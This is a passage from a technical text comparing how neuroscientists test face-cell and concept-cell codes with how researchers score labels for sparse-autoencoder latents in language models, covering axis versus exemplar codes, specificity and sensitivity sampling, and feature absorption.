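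Each control takes little more work than collecting the lists. To test a claim about one unit, a researcher can collect the unit's top examples separately from several datasets, add the top examples for a few random directions and some randomly chosen inputs, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to label them all. If the labels for the random directions are just as clear, the clarity of the unit's label is no evidence that the network has a dedicated unit for X. The label may still describe the unit's strongest responses correctly, and the researcher can then test it on inputs that weren't selected for their activation.

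## Telling a preferred item from a preferred direction

A cell that fires most strongly to photographs of Ann may be tuned to her face, so that its response weakens as faces differ more from hers. Or its response may increase with a single property, such as the distance between the eyes, that is larger in Ann than in anyone else the experimenter showed. Either way, the top examples are pictures of Ann. The two kinds of cell respond very differently to other faces, but an experimenter has to choose those faces carefully to see the difference.

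### Two codes with the same top example

We can treat a face as a point in a *face space*, whose coordinates measure how the face differs from the average one. In an *exemplar code*, a cell's response to a face $\mathbf{f}$ depends on its distance from one stored point $\mathbf{e}$:

$$r = h(\|\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{e}\|)$$

The function $h$ falls as the distance grows, so the response drops in every direction from $\mathbf{e}$. In an *axis code*, the response grows along one direction $\mathbf{c}$ and stays the same along every direction at right angles to it:

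$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f} + c_0$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant. The response of a real cell may rise along a curve instead of a straight line.

Suppose faces vary only in eye spacing ($x$) and hair darkness ($y$), with the average face at $(0, 0)$. An exemplar cell has its stored point at $(2, 0)$ and responds with $10 - 3d$, where $d$ is the distance from that point. An axis cell responds with $4 + 3x$.

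| Face | Eye spacing $x$ | Hair darkness $y$ | Exemplar cell | Axis cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1.9 | 3 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| F | 1.9 | −3 | 1.0 | 9.7 |

Face A ranks first for both cells, and an experimenter who showed only faces A to D would get identical responses from the two. The cells respond differently to faces E and F, which have nearly A's eye spacing but very different hair. They also respond differently to a caricature of A at $(4, 0)$, which raises the axis cell's response to 16 and lowers the exemplar cell's to 4.

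Showing more faces at random may not help. The squared distance in the exemplar code expands to

$$\|\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{e}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{f} + \|\mathbf{f}\|^2$$

If all the faces are equally far from the average, $\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$ is constant and the response depends only on $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{f}$. On those faces, an exemplar cell is also an axis cell with a curved response, so no analysis can distinguish the two. Random points in a space with many dimensions of similar variance are nearly this way, because they are almost equally far from the centre. The experimenter therefore needs faces that share the same position along the supposed axis but differ a lot in directions perpendicular to it.

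### Reconstructing faces from 205 cells

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, ran this test on two macaque monkeys. They recorded from 205 cells in face patches, areas of the temporal lobe that respond much more to faces than to other things. Of these cells, 106 were in the middle patches and 99 were in the anterior medial patch (AM), which seems to be the final stage of face processing in the inferior temporal cortex. In earlier recordings, some AM cells had looked like exemplar cells because they fired to only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned.

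To build a face space, Chang and Tsao marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs and used their positions to describe each face's shape. They warped each photograph until its points matched the average positions, so that the remaining differences were in appearance, such as skin and hair tones. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Every setting of these 50 numbers corresponds to a realistic face that a computer can draw. The monkeys saw 2,000 random faces from this space, each shown three to five times for 150 milliseconds.

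A cell's axis came from its *spike-triggered average*, the average of all the faces' coordinates with each face weighted by the number of impulses it evoked. Unlike a list of top examples, this average uses weak responses as well as strong ones. Responses rose steadily along the axis, so Chang and Tsao could approximate the whole population with one linear equation:

$$\mathbf{R} = S\mathbf{F} + \mathbf{C}$$

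$\mathbf{F}$ holds the 50 coordinates of a face, $\mathbf{R}$ the responses of all the cells and $\mathbf{C}$ their constants. Each row of $S$ holds the slopes of one cell. In the reverse direction, a linear regression fitted on 1,999 faces predicted the coordinates of the remaining face from the responses. The reconstructed faces strongly resembled the originals. With all the cells, the prediction was closer to the right face than to any of 39 others about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. People asked which of two faces matched a reconstruction chose correctly 88 percent of the time, and 70 percent when the wrong face was the closest of 39 candidates.

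Good reconstructions don't show that the individual cells use an axis code. Chang and Tsao also simulated 2,000 exemplar cells and found that the main patterns in the cells' joint activity varied almost linearly with the face coordinates. A linear decoder could therefore probably reconstruct faces from exemplar cells too.

### Very different faces, the same response

The evidence about individual cells comes from their responses along directions at right angles to each cell's axis. An exemplar cell should have a bell-shaped response along these directions, highest near the stored face and lower on both sides. Simulated exemplar cells with the same noise and sparseness as the AM cells had this shape. The AM cells' responses were almost flat, even flatter than those of simulated cells whose response fell off eight times more slowly across the axis than along it.

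Chang and Tsao then tested a prediction while still recording from the cell. They computed its axis, generated a grid of 144 faces that varied along the axis and along the main direction perpendicular to it, and showed these to the monkey. In 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5 percent as much in the perpendicular direction as along the axis. Faces that looked completely different but had the same position on the axis produced nearly the same response.

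This also explains the apparent exemplar cells. One AM cell responded strongly to three of 25 faces that had no obvious resemblance. All three were near the same end of the cell's axis but far apart in directions perpendicular to it. The cell's response rose steeply only near that end, which few faces reached. A cell can therefore fire to only a few individuals without storing any of them, and someone who labelled this cell from its strongest responses would be looking for a likeness that the three faces don't share.

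On new faces, the axis model explained 57 percent of the variance in the responses of 32 cells and the exemplar model explained 42 percent, though both allowed a curved response. About 71 percent of the variance was reproducible across sets of presentations, so the axis model missed about a fifth of what a perfect model could have explained.

The axis also depends on the space. When Chang and Tsao took principal components of the raw images without first aligning the faces, an axis model explained only 30 percent. This partly answers Rossion and Taubert (2017), who objected in a commentary that the study had no null hypothesis and asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruits might have done as well, but nobody has tested such a space. In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (2021), Chang, Egger and colleagues compared several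 face spaces. Networks trained to identify faces explained the cells' responses poorly, mainly because the cells also respond to features irrelevant to identity, such as illumination. A cell's response can thus be flat along every direction of one space and still vary with something that space leaves out.

### Whether familiar faces are different

Bowers's grandmother cells stand for familiar people, and he objects that no theory predicts a cell in a monkey's brain for an unfamiliar human face. He is right that the faces were unfamiliar to Chang and Tsao's monkeys, but their result still bears on the threshold he says a grandmother cell uses. Suppose an animal knows only faces A to D in the table. Only A exceeds a threshold of 9 on the axis cell, so the cell would look like a grandmother cell for A. But face E, a stranger, also exceeds the threshold, and an animal that relied on this cell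 alone would mistake E for A. A convincing test of Bowers's hypothesis therefore needs both familiar faces and strangers who differ from them in directions perpendicular to the axis.

*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. The researchers recorded from AM and from face patches in the temporal pole and the perirhinal cortex, which is important for visual memory. The monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones, which they had watched in pictures and videos every day for at least a month. When an axis was fitted separately to each set, it explained the responses to the 36 familiar faces about as well as the responses to 36 unfamiliar ones.

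In AM and the perirhinal cortex, however, the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were similar at first and then diverged, after about 105 milliseconds in AM and somewhat later in the perirhinal cortex. As a result, the familiar faces that drove a cell most strongly were often in the middle of the axis for unfamiliar faces, not at its end. Collecting top examples from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces would combine two codes. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports a similar change between kinds of input. Axes measured with objects were uncorrelated with axes measured with faces, and the face axis matched the object axis only until about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

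These results are evidence against grandmother cells in AM and the perirhinal cortex, but don't rule them out. Liang She and colleagues computed the axes from 20 face features, so each axis required 21 coefficients. Thirty-six faces are too few to also map how the response varies at right angles to the axis, so the study could have missed a narrow peak at one familiar face.

The temporal pole is a more disputed case. In *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021) found cells there that responded to personally familiar faces. They didn't propose one cell per person. Rockefeller University's *Scientists discover a new class of neurons for remembering faces* describes the cells as a population that collectively remembers grandma's face. Liang She and colleagues found stronger responses to unfamiliar faces in the same area. They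 point out that the earlier study showed no unfamiliar faces, but compared personally familiar faces with ones the monkeys knew from pictures.

Chang and Tsao expect any cells that identify individuals to come after the face patches in the processing pathway. Such cells would be easy to build from axis cells, for instance by comparing the responses of many axis cells and keeping only the highest. The hippocampus, where researchers found concept cells in humans, is a natural place to look for them.

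### Human cells that respond to similar faces

Some concept cells respond to two or three people, and the usual explanation is that the patient associates these people with each other. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, proposed that some of these cells respond to several people because they look alike instead.

Twelve patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Cao and colleagues analysed 1,577 neurons and called a neuron an identity neuron if its firing differed significantly between celebrities and its response to at least one of them was two standard deviations above its mean response to all 50. Of the 155 neurons that qualified, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several.

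To build the face space, they took the activations of thousands of units in a network trained to recognise faces and compressed them to two dimensions, keeping similar faces close together. They then mapped each neuron's firing onto this space and looked for regions where the firing was higher than in 1,000 random shuffles of the responses. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities the neuron responded to lay in one such region.

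Cao and colleagues call this a region-based code. It resembles an exemplar code with a wide peak, but the peak need not be centred on anyone's face. They found no more axis-tuned neurons than expected by chance. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* suggests how axis and region codes may fit together. It reports axis coding in the human ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, and neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to regions of the space those axes define. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* reports similar region coding for objects in general, in a sample of 3,173 neurons.

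Looks and associations are hard to separate because people who rate two celebrities as related also tend to rate them as looking alike. The patients' two ratings had a correlation of 0.40. Of the 62 neurons that Cao and colleagues could classify, 16 followed visual similarity only, 6 followed association only, 21 followed both, and 19 followed neither.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, don't accept that these neurons respond to visual features. They object that the patients saw each picture only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many responses could be false positives. This is a serious problem, because a significance level of 5 percent would let through about 79 of 1,577 neurons with no preference. The second condition would remove some of these, but chance could still account for up to half of the 155 identity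 neurons. Having ten photographs of each celebrity makes the average response to a person more reliable, but the map of a region depends on the single presentations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find the regions arbitrary in shape, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside.

Their argument about timing is weaker. They write that a delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception, but that was the delay for neurons that responded to a single celebrity. The neurons with visual regions responded after 264 milliseconds, and those that followed association responded after 387. Cao and colleagues take this order as evidence that the visual neurons belong to an earlier stage. But an early response fits either explanation, because Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that some neurons in this region respond to a newly learned associate as quickly as to the original picture.

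Finally, Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that association could still explain the regions. They give the example of a cell that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren, who looks nothing like him. Both actors appeared in *Rocky* films, but the cell did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Visual similarity explains this cell's responses poorly, but the cell is not a counterexample to Cao and colleagues, who also report neurons that follow association.

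The best evidence for visual regions comes from strangers' faces. For 26 neurons, the region found using celebrity faces also contained some faces from a set of 144 strangers. These neurons fired more to the strangers inside the region than to those outside. Association is a much less likely cause of this difference because the patients had never seen these people. But the effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and a stranger can remind a patient of someone familiar.

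### An experiment to separate looks from associations

An experiment could settle the question for a given cell by varying appearance and association separately. After a screening session finds a cell that responds to some person, the experimenters would choose strangers who look like that person and associates who don't. They would show each picture many times, and use one half of the presentations to find the cell's region and the other half to test it. The two explanations predict different responses:

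| Input | Cell tuned to appearance | Cell tuned to associations |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who looks like the person | response | no response |
| Associate who looks different | no response | response |
| The person's written name | no response | response |
| Different-looking stranger, before learning | no response | no response |
| The same stranger, after the patient learns to pair the two | no response | possible new response |

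The last row is feasible. In an experiment that Arruda and Quian Quiroga review, some neurons in this region started responding to a new associate within a session. In about half of these cases, the new response was as fast as the original one, so the patient was probably not just recalling the first person.

A series of pictures that gradually turns the person's face into a stranger's would help with strangers who remind the patient of someone. The firing of a cell that responds to appearance should change gradually with the picture, while the firing of a cell that responds to the person should drop at about the point where the patient stops recognising them. Many cells will probably show a mixture, as 21 of the 62 neurons did, so the experiment is more likely to measure how common each kind of response is than to rule one out.

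### Varying the input along and across a direction

Artificial units can have the same ambiguity even when training assigns each one an identity. Chang and Tsao trained an image network to name 500 people, with one final-layer unit for each person. An axis model explained 80 percent of the variance in these units' activations, while an exemplar model explained only 67.5 percent. The network names a person by finding the most active of the 500 units, so a unit can respond strongly to the wrong person without causing an error, as long as the correct person's unit responds more strongly. Other networks may differ. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports region-based coding in the units of a face-recognition network.

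An SAE latent has an axis code in activation space by construction, because its activation depends only on the dot product of the model's activations with the latent's encoder weights. We still have to find out which changes in the text move the model's activations along that axis. If a latent's top twenty examples are all furious complaints about delayed flights, the latent may respond to anger, to complaints, to delayed flights, or only to the combination.

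To test whether a latent responds to anger in general, a researcher can write versions of one complaint that range from polite to furious. The researcher can then keep the anger fixed while changing the subject from flights to hotels or noisy neighbours, and the form from a letter to a diary entry or a line in a play. If the activation rises with the anger and hardly changes with the rest, "anger" is a good label. If every change lowers the activation, the latent responds to something much closer to the original examples.

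Several details of the monkey experiments also apply to testing latents. Chang and Tsao tested the directions across the axis in which faces varied most, since small changes would leave almost any cell's response flat. They also reported the variation across the axis as a fraction of the variation along it, which is more informative than calling the response flat. With a latent, the changes should start from a text that activates it well, because a latent at zero often stays at zero whatever the researcher changes. The researcher should also change things that seem unlikely to matter, because they may matter anyway, as illumination did for the face cells.

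When a unit responds equally to two very different inputs, the next step is to look for what the inputs share. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used two kinds of model, one that emphasises texture and one that emphasises objects, to generate images that would activate neurons in monkeys. Many neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to both kinds of image. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to small motifs found in both, not to whole objects.

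### The strongest negative responses

The faces a cell responds to least provide another test. For an exemplar cell, these are the faces furthest from its stored point, which can lie in many directions and have nothing in common. An axis cell responds least to faces at the other end of its axis, so they should resemble each other as much as its top examples do.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* examined both ends of the response range for neurons in the monkey visual areas V1 and V4. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, ranked 1.2 million images by the prediction, and compared the ten images at each end. They focused on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images. In V1, the top images were more alike than random images for 293 of 315 such neurons, and the bottom images were for 281.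 In V4, both were for all 168. For example, a neuron might fire most to one texture and fall below its resting rate for another.

In V4, an image's similarity to a neuron's top and bottom images together explained 23 percent of the variance in these neurons' predicted responses. Replacing either set with random images lowered this figure, so a label based on the top images alone would leave out part of what drives the neuron. For sparse neurons, the bottom images added almost nothing. These neurons barely respond to most images, so which ones rank lowest is more or less accidental.

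Most SAE latents are like the sparse neurons, because a ReLU sets their negative values to zero. A researcher can still rank inputs by the value before the ReLU, but interference can produce the lowest values, as green and blue did for red in the three-colour example. A coherent list of inputs with very negative values may therefore show only which other features interfere with this one. The bottom list is more useful for a direction read without a ReLU. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some pairs of features pointed in exactly opposite directions. The top examples for such a direction show one feature, and the bottom examples show the other.

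## Scoring a label on weak responses and missed cases

After labelling a unit from its top examples, a researcher still has to check whether the label fits inputs that activate the unit more weakly (specificity) and whether the unit responds to other inputs that fit the label (sensitivity). The researcher can sample inputs for the first check from the unit's activations, but has to use the label to choose inputs for the second, because the unit may not respond to them.

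### Sampling every level of activation

To measure specificity, we divide the unit's activations above the threshold into bands by strength and draw the same number of inputs at random from each band. A person or a language model then decides whether each input fits the label, following a written rule and without seeing the activation. Plotting the share that fit against the activation level shows how weak an activation can be before the label stops fitting. We sample by band because strong activations are rare. If a unit is active 10,000 times, a plain random sample of 250 activations would include about five of the 200 strongest.

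In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues used this procedure on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their best-known neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider", much as the Halle Berry cell responded to her in different forms. They published level-by-level scores only for three other neurons. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they divided the range from the most negative to the most positive activation into equal bands. Filling the outermost bands can require searching millions of images. A person who couldn't see the activations then sorted about 650 images into categories.

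More than 90 percent of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. For another neuron, labelled "East Africa", the subject of the images changed more abruptly as activation weakened. Its strongest activations were on flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so a label based on the top images would have been wrong about most of what the neuron responds to.

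The appendix to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also explains that these curves measure the neuron's specificity but not its sensitivity. Most images give an activation near zero. Any pictures of Trump that the neuron misses are among them, and a sample of a few dozen of these images will almost never include one.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent and its weaker activations

Templeton and colleagues scored SAE latents in a similar way. For each of four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, they took roughly 1,000 activations and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted the text. A score of 0 meant that the label was unrelated to the passage, and 1 meant that it was only vaguely related or fitted text some distance from the active token. A score of 2 meant that the label fitted the token loosely or fitted the text near it, and 3 meant that it fitted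 cleanly. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

The strongest activations of all four latents scored high, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. One latent's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, but some of its weak activations were on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues chose these four because their labels were straightforward, so the scores are not typical of the SAE's latents. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the previous layer.

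They offer several explanations for the fall. Each would leave different traces in the weak examples and calls for a different response.

| Possible explanation | What the weak examples would look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The activation measures the model's confidence | Hints of the bridge that leave room for doubt | Keep the label and treat weak activations as weak evidence |
| The latent also responds to related ideas | Other San Francisco landmarks | Widen the label, or keep it and state a threshold |
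| The SAE has failed to separate two features | Two themes, each coherent | Look for separate latents in a larger SAE |
| Other features interfere | No shared theme, but a feature with a similar direction is active each time | Raise the threshold |
| The label is slightly wrong | A theme that the strong examples share and the label omits | Rewrite the label and score it on a new sample |

The new sample in the last row is necessary because a label rewritten to fit the old sample will fit that sample even if the label is wrong.

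Some odd responses may reflect shared spelling rather than meaning, as the title *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* suggests. In that paper, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and found it difficult to tell latents with similar themes apart. A label that scores well on one latent can therefore score just as well on its neighbours. Scoring the label on the neighbours' activations would reveal this.

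### Whether the largest activations matter most

Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about low scores for weak activations, because they expect very weak ones to mean little. They have also seen that zeroing activations below a threshold can improve specificity without much increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. Finally, they argue that the largest activations, which are specific, have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

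For activations taken one at a time, this is a reasonable assumption, because a latent's contribution is proportional to its activation. But weak activations are much more numerous. Goh and colleagues note that the tails of neurons' activations tend to follow an exponential distribution. If all of a latent's nonzero activations did the same, the strongest fraction $q$ of them would supply this share of the latent's total activation:

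$$q\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{q}\right)$$

The strongest 1 percent of activations would supply 5.6 percent of the latent's total contribution, and the strongest 10 percent would supply 33 percent. Most of that contribution would then come from activations that never appear in a list of top examples.

The small increase in reconstruction error is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the error squares each discrepancy. Under the same assumption, the weaker half of the activations would make up 15 percent of the total activation but only 3 percent of the sum of squares. Dropping them could barely change the error while removing about 15 percent of what the latent adds to the model.

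For neurons, the small causal effect that Oikarinen and Weng found for the highest activations is evidence against the claim. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) goes further and labels ranges of a neuron's activations instead of whole neurons. It reports that a neuron's activations on one concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that different concepts have different means. Its method, NeuronLens, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activations on a concept, then assigns the concept a range around $\mu$ whose width depends on $\sigma$ and an adjustable number $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ widens the range, which then covers more of the concept's activations but also more that belong to something else.

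Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 5 on legal text and 2 on sports text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If each topic's range extends two standard deviations either side of its mean, activations from 4 to 6 belong to law and those from 1 to 3 to sports. The top examples would all be legal text, so a reader who saw only those would not learn that the neuron also distinguishes sports from other text.

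However, a range computed this way describes only where a concept's activations fall, not what else falls there. Suppose that activations on other text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that there are 1,000 other tokens for every legal token and every sports token. About 16 percent of the other tokens then fall between 1 and 3, so the sports range contains roughly 165 of them for each sports token in it. The legal range contains about one for every 30 legal tokens. The neuron is therefore useful for detecting legal text but not sports, although it carries information about both that later units could combine with other neurons' activations.

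The largest activations matter most for detecting a rare concept with one unit and a threshold, but an explanation of what the network computes has to account for the weaker ones too.

### One latent, three scores

A label's score also depends on how the researcher samples the test inputs. The table shows a made-up latent that is active 10,000 times in a dataset. Activation is given as a fraction of the latent's maximum. A judge read all 20 inputs in the top band and 50 from each of the other bands.

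| Activation | Number of activations | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 180 | 96% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 800 | 80% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 20% |

The label scores 100 percent on the top twenty inputs. Its unweighted average across the five bands is 69 percent. Weighting each band by its number of activations gives 35 percent, which is what we would expect from a random sample of everything that activates the latent. All three figures are correct, but only the last is the latent's specificity with the threshold at zero. Its sampling error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the two lowest bands, so extra judging would help most there.

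Raising the threshold to 0.4 increases specificity to 83 percent but discards about 2,700 of the roughly 3,500 activations that fit the label. A report that gives one specificity figure should therefore state the threshold and how many fitting activations fall below it.

Random inputs that don't activate the latent at all lower the score in another way. In many label tests, including the one by Korznikov and colleagues, half of the passages activate the latent. Suppose that a language model, using the label, picks 90 percent of the active passages and 10 percent of the silent ones. Then 90 percent of its answers are right, and 90 percent of the passages it picks activate the latent.

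Suppose we run the same test on 100,000 random passages, of which 100 activate the latent. The model picks 90 of those and 9,990 silent ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its picks activate the latent. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but a model that ignored the label and always predicted silence would reach 99.9 percent. Silent passages drawn at random may be easier to reject than those in the balanced test, but even if the model wrongly picked only 1 percent of them, 8 percent of its picks would activate the latent.

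When the model picks a passage that doesn't activate the latent, the label may be so broad that it fits unrelated text, or the latent may have failed to activate on a true instance of the concept. Counting wrong predictions doesn't distinguish these two cases, so sensitivity has to be tested separately.

### Starting from the label

To measure sensitivity, we define X and, without looking at the unit, collect inputs that contain X. The inputs can come from a dataset people have already sorted, a search, or a language model given only the definition. A judge confirms that each input contains X. We then run the network on the inputs and count how many activate the unit above the threshold.

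With text, we also have to decide in advance which tokens count. A 50-token passage gives a latent 50 chances to be active, including on words unrelated to X. Running the same count on similar passages without X shows how many hits to expect anyway. The inputs should cover the different forms that X takes, preferably with results reported separately for each form. A unit that responds to every photograph of an owl and to no drawing of one has a sensitivity of 50 percent on an even mixture, which is wrong for both photographs and drawings.

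Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity difficult to measure rigorously because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label, and so miss text chosen to match the label. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent was active on every version and had the highest average activation of any latent.

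They tested another latent with examples they wrote themselves. It responded to a misspelled variable name in the programming languages Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typos in code" seemed to fit. But it also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they changed the label to "errors in code". They suspect that many other latents represent different kinds of error, and don't claim that this one covers them all.

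Goh and colleagues used an image search to check how the Trump neuron responds to different people. They searched for each person "giving a speech at a microphone" to keep the setting roughly the same, and discarded pictures without a clear view of the face. Search engines return some kinds of images more often than others, though, and the researchers acknowledge that such samples may not be representative.

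### Latents with good labels and many misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test thousands of latents without labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the properties these passages shared, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated it.

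The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. A latent had to be active at least 15 times in two million tokens, and at least 90 percent of its passages had to still activate it after being trimmed to the active token and ten tokens on either side. Most of the latents that passed had high sensitivity, but some with good labels did not.

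| Latents with a label score of at least 0.9 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 100% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| Sensitivity of 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity of zero | 8 | 0.6% |

Three of the eight zero scores may be artefacts, because the generated passages began with the words meant to activate the latent. With ten texts per latent, a score of zero is also consistent with a true sensitivity as high as 26 percent. The eight latents are still poor detectors, but the evidence doesn't show that they are completely insensitive.

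The misses were mostly real, at least by human standards of similarity, and not the result of bad imitations. Tian and colleagues showed people the original passages for a latent along with one new text, without saying where it came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents, the judges rated 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals and one text unrelated. They rated real activating passages indistinguishable 83 percent of the time.

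The filters probably make the overall results look better than they are. In a set of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the researchers removed latents that failed on their own shortened passages and 0.98 afterwards. This filter is reasonable, because a latent that needs a long context will fail on a short text for a trivial reason. But latents that depend on long contexts go untested, as do all the rare ones.

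The test also starts from the latent's own examples, so it doesn't measure the sensitivity of the label. If a latent responds only to owls in children's stories, GPT-4.1-mini will write more children's stories about owls, and the latent will score well. The score won't show that a latent labeled "owls" misses every owl in a field guide. In preliminary trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. A latent is therefore likely to miss more of what its label describes than these figures suggest, and testing with texts written from the label would measure those misses.

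Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in seven types of SAE, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to reduce the problems of large SAEs.

### Why a latent for words starting with S misses "short"

Some of these misses have a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, a property anyone can check for every word in the vocabulary. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to respond to words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity into one number, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for forms of the word "short" activated instead.

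Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. It can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", and the penalty on activity that makes the SAE sparse causes it. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The model's activations contain $\mathbf{s}$ on most S words and $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ on "short".

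The SAE can reconstruct "short" with two latents, one for each direction, both with an activation of 1. The penalty is then $2\lambda$. Or it can give the "short" latent the decoder vector $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and keep the S latent silent. The reconstruction is equally perfect, but the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.4\lambda$. For this to work, the S latent has to be active on other S words and silent on "short", and encoder weights of $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t}$ achieve that:

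$$(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t}) \cdot \mathbf{s} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t}) \cdot (\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the solution in which the S latent has an exception for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. One feature was present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features appeared only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate on any input containing both. It therefore missed one in five instances of the common feature, even though the data contained no noise or ambiguity.

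Two experiments in Gemma indicate that the "short" latent carries the information about the first letter. Setting that latent to zero reduced the model's tendency to answer "S" far more than setting any other latent to zero. When the "starts with S" direction was first removed from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents active at a time. Their measure counts a miss as absorption only if the expected latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. The sparsest SAEs tended to have first-letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with many active latents tended to have the reverse. Changing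 the sparsity can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but it didn't eliminate absorption.

Top examples can't reveal absorption. A list of twenty S words without "short" looks complete, and the label "starts with S" fits all of them. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the activation on "short" is zero. A researcher can detect absorption by collecting the misses and looking at what they have in common. If the misses are concentrated on a few words, and a more specific latent is active on each one, absorption is the likely cause.

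*Feature splitting* looks similar to absorption but is easier to repair. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each misses the other's words, but together they detect nearly all of them. An absorbed feature can be scattered over latents for "short", "snake" and so on, and recovering it may require a very large number of them.

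No SAE latent matched a linear probe, a classifier trained to read the first letter from all of the model's activations at that place. So the activations contained information that the latent lacked. Someone with labelled examples can avoid the problem by training a probe. To fix the SAEs themselves, Chanin and colleagues suggest training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first, or using penalties that allow for hierarchies of features, but they tested neither.

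The penalty on activity may not be the only cause of such gaps. Goh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CLIP's own neurons, which are not SAE latents. A neuron for the United States generally didn't respond to places that had a more specific neuron, such as the West Coast, while a neuron for Europe did respond to the names of European cities. An unexpected lack of response can therefore also reflect how the network itself divides up its concepts.

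### Latents that only just qualify

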